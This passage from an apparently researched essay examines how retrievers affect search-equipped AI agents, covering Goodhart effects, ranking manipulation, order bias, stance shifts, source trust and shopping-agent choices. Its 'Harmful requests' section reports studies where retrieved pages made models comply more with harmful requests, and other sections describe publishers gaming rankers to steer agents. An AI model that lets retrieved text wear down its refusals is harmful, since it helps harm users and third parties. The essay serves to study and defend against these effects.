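For 1,000 candidates it comes to 3.24.

| Correlation of score and value | Expected value of the document chosen | Loss compared with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.24 |

With a correlation of 0, the retriever does no better than picking at random. With 0.5, its choice is still far better than average, but a perfect judge choosing from only ten candidates would do nearly as well (1.54).

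Nobody knows the correlation $r$ for the documents agents read. The nearest figure is the correlation of 0.73 that Huffman and Hochster found between relevance and satisfaction, but they measured it across people's searches rather than across documents.

In this model, a larger pool of candidates always helps as long as $r$ is positive. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls a case like this benign. But the benefit depends on the errors in the score being normally distributed. If a few documents get hugely inflated scores, as a links page full of query words might, they rank first, and a larger pool contains more of them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calculates that, with errors of this kind, safely selecting the top 1% can require a correlation of 0.99995.

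Both papers are about the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this happens. The table shows the mildest, called regressional, in which the proxy is simply imperfect. In another, called adversarial, other people exploit the proxy.

Website owners have a reason to do this, because they want their pages to rank well. Suppose they add features that raise a page's score by an amount $X$ but do nothing for its reader. If $X$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$ and has nothing to do with the page's value or original score, the correlation falls to

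$$r'=\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

With $r=0.9$ and $\sigma=1$, the new correlation is 0.64, and the expected value of the top-scoring page out of 1,000 falls from 2.92 to 2.06. The order wouldn't change if every owner added the same amount to their page's score. The correlation would fall further if the owners of the least useful pages added the most. Some retrievers' preference for machine-written text is one possible source of $X$.

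In a simulation called *CHASE* (2026), one language model repeatedly rewrote documents so that another would rank them higher. Across six subject areas, the features the ranking rewarded became less closely tied to quality, though the documents changed in quite different ways in each area. A third language model judged quality, so human readers might have disagreed.

Competition for rank also makes documents more alike. According to *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), less successful publishers tend to imitate top-ranked pages. In *CSP* (2025), a simulator of such competitions, language models reduced the variety of documents more than human writers had in earlier contests. But some changes that raise a document's rank also make it more useful. A publisher who adds the doses for kidney disease to a general guideline would do both. *Stability in Competitive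 Search with Results Diversification* (2026) focuses on changes that don't lower a document's quality.

### Accuracy and the order of results

The most familiar effect of retrieval is on accuracy. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with a stronger retriever on BrowseComp-Plus, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 more than doubled.

Even the order of two documents can affect an agent's answer. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) invented people and events so that agents couldn't answer from memory. The first page of results always had one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one that was neutral. Agents gave the wrong answer more often when the document supporting it came before the one supporting the right answer than when it came after. The increase ranged from 7.6 to 66 percentage points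 across nine models. It was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tenth model had too many missing responses to judge.

When the models instead received all five documents on the question in full, nine out of ten showed no detectable effect of order. Xiao and Yu suggest that active search makes agents more sensitive to order, but much of the difference may arise simply because agents read fewer documents. In the example they print, three documents support the right answer and two the wrong one. An agent with three tool calls could search once and open two documents, which might leave it with one on each side. A model with all five could see which answer had more support. Ranking may matter most when the agent stops before it has enough evidence to settle the question.

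### Harmful requests

Retrieved pages can also weaken a model's refusals. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models harmful requests and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 without a retrieved page, 2.66 with a page on the request's subject and 1.72 with an unrelated page. Even pages that warned against the behaviour raised the average. The effects were much smaller on most of the closed commercial models tested.

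Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, found less of an effect from topic alone. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. All five models gave unsafe responses most often when the documents included the answer. Compared with no documents, on-topic documents without the answer left the rate of unsafe responses about the same or lower for three models, raised it slightly for a fourth, and raised it clearly for Qwen-2.5-7B. Unrelated documents led to the safest behaviour. The two studies delivered documents to the models in different ways, which may be why their results differ for documents that are only on topic.

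A relevance label doesn't record whether anyone ought to help with the request. A retriever that improved by the usual measures would find the answer to a harmful question more often, so the model or a separate filter has to prevent the harm. Testing the model without documents isn't enough, because Qwen was the third safest of the five models without them but the least safe when the answer was available.

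### Disputed questions

On matters of opinion, the ranking can determine which side an agent takes. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took arguments on 107 disputed issues from an encyclopedia's debate site. They asked five language models neutrally worded questions about all 107 issues, and asked four more models about the ten issues that had divided the first five most. They varied only the arguments supplied with each question.

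When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given no arguments, its answers were evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal 100% of the time when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97% of the time when given only arguments against. A single dissenting argument could also have a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B always took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, when given only arguments against it, but did so just 6.7% of the time when one favourable argument was added.

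These are extreme cases. Across all 107 issues, the five models scored only 5 to 7 out of 100 for how far arguments reversed their stance. The scale is strict because it counts only reversals and gives most weight to cases with equal numbers of arguments on each side. It also isn't obvious what a good score would be, because a model that ignored every argument would be a poor researcher. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that reading shifts models' stated beliefs more consistently than their behavior.

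### Sources and products

Agents don't trust all retrieved text equally. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts attributed to different sources, and 11 preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users. This preference could protect a user from a poor ranking, but models may give too much weight to a source's name. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), swapping only the source names on news stories changed which stories the models selected.

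Audits of commercial products differ on whether AI search leads to better sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that sites cited in the summaries above Google's results had an average credibility score of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for first-page results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that, for medical questions, commercial health publishers appeared more often in the summaries' citations than in ordinary results, while academic and government health services appeared less often.

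Findings on the variety of sources are also mixed. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that AI search engines draw on a broader and less popular set of sites. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), OpenAI's search model shared only 25% of its 100 most-cited sites with Google's ordinary results, but it cited a median of only three sources per answer. These audits compare whole products, so they can't separate the retriever's influence from the language model's.

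*SafeSearch* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test because it compared the same agent with and without search. With search, the agent was more willing to accept risky medical treatments, often because it had retrieved unreliable sources such as personal blogs. About 4% of the 8,933 websites in a sample of Google results were probably content farms, which publish low-value articles to attract search traffic.

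The clearest measurements of how position affects an agent's choices come from shopping. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose from pages of eight products and randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be about five times as likely to be chosen in the middle of the top row. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Position also affected the models' choices when they received a ranked list of data instead of a web page.

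The positions were random, so they were unrelated to product quality. In a real shop, good products may rank higher, so some preference for the top could be sensible. But the agent would then be relying on a ranking that may reflect the shop's profits as well as the buyer's interests. Anyone who manipulated a ranking could also exploit these effects, so Triedman and Shmatikov want developers to defend retrieval systems against such manipulation.

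### How far a capable agent can protect itself

A strong agent may not need a retriever that shares its user's standard of relevance, because it can reword its queries, compare sources and ignore bad results. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports 83.1% accuracy on deep research questions with GPT-5.5 and well-configured BM25, which isn't trained on relevance labels. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a coding agent had to find the files that needed changing in 96 tasks. Its share of exact matches varied by only about 0.04 across grep, a keyword index and an embedding retriever. On 30 of the tasks, the share ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across different language models and set-ups.

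These results are strong evidence that the language model often matters more than the retriever. But research questions like these contain clues that help rule out wrong answers, and code has exact names to search for. Without such help, an agent that left the kidneys out of its query would take the general guideline on anticoagulants for a good result.

Agents also vary in how well they correct themselves. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a record of ten unproductive search steps and others an equally long but neutral record. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next moved to a productive line of search 23.5% of the time after the unproductive steps and 87% of the time after the neutral ones. The rate fell by between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven other models and did not fall for one, so most agents still changed course.

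When a question included the user's mistaken guess, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, mainly because its searches returned the evidence against the guess less often. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading answer raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points but lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5, even though MiniMax opened more of that evidence.

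Retrieval corrects many errors, which is the best objection to treating it mainly as a danger. On ordinary factual questions, the five models Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested answered 4% to 10% correctly without documents and 82% to 92% when the documents included the answer. They answered 20% to 33% correctly when the documents had less of the right evidence and more distracting text. An agent with an imperfect retriever would usually serve the daughter better than one without retrieval.

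### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Disclosing who labelled a retriever's training data would help developers choose a test with a different labeller, though it wouldn't change the retriever's rankings. A useful disclosure would also cover what the labellers saw and where the negative examples came from. Even that wouldn't be enough, because retrievers trained on the same labels can keep different preferences from pretraining. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that show how shopping agents respond to position, price and endorsements. Developers could publish similar measurements for retrievers, which would be more informative than the labels' origin alone.

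Kim and colleagues' method retrains the retriever to offset a known bias. This works when the language model is sensitive enough to the retriever, but someone has to decide what the answers should look like. Even an equal split between men and women is a standard that the user may not have chosen.

The evidence is better for giving the retriever the purpose of a search, since agents became more accurate when AgentIR received their reasoning along with their sub-queries. However, the purpose of one search isn't the same as the user's purpose, and the agent must also act on what it learns about the user. In *AdaptArena* (2026), web agents retrieved the right record of a user's past behaviour 72% of the time, but their actions matched the user's preference only 22% to 30% of the time.

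Instructions also have limits. Telling Allouah and colleagues' shopping agents to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less swayed by the "Overall Pick" label, but position still had some effect on their choices. Passing on the user's purpose also reduces privacy, and the daughter may not want an outside search company to receive her mother's medical details.

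Of these remedies, only testing against users' own judgements directly measures whether the agent served its user. It can also reveal problems that automatic measures miss, as the MyScholarQA interviews showed. But users change their minds, and they can be wrong about facts, so a cardiologist should check the dose while the daughter judges whether the answer helped her.

A developer could combine this with Kim and colleagues' design by changing only the retriever and asking users to compare the two answers without knowing which retriever the agent used for each. The best time to ask the daughter would be after Thursday's appointment.
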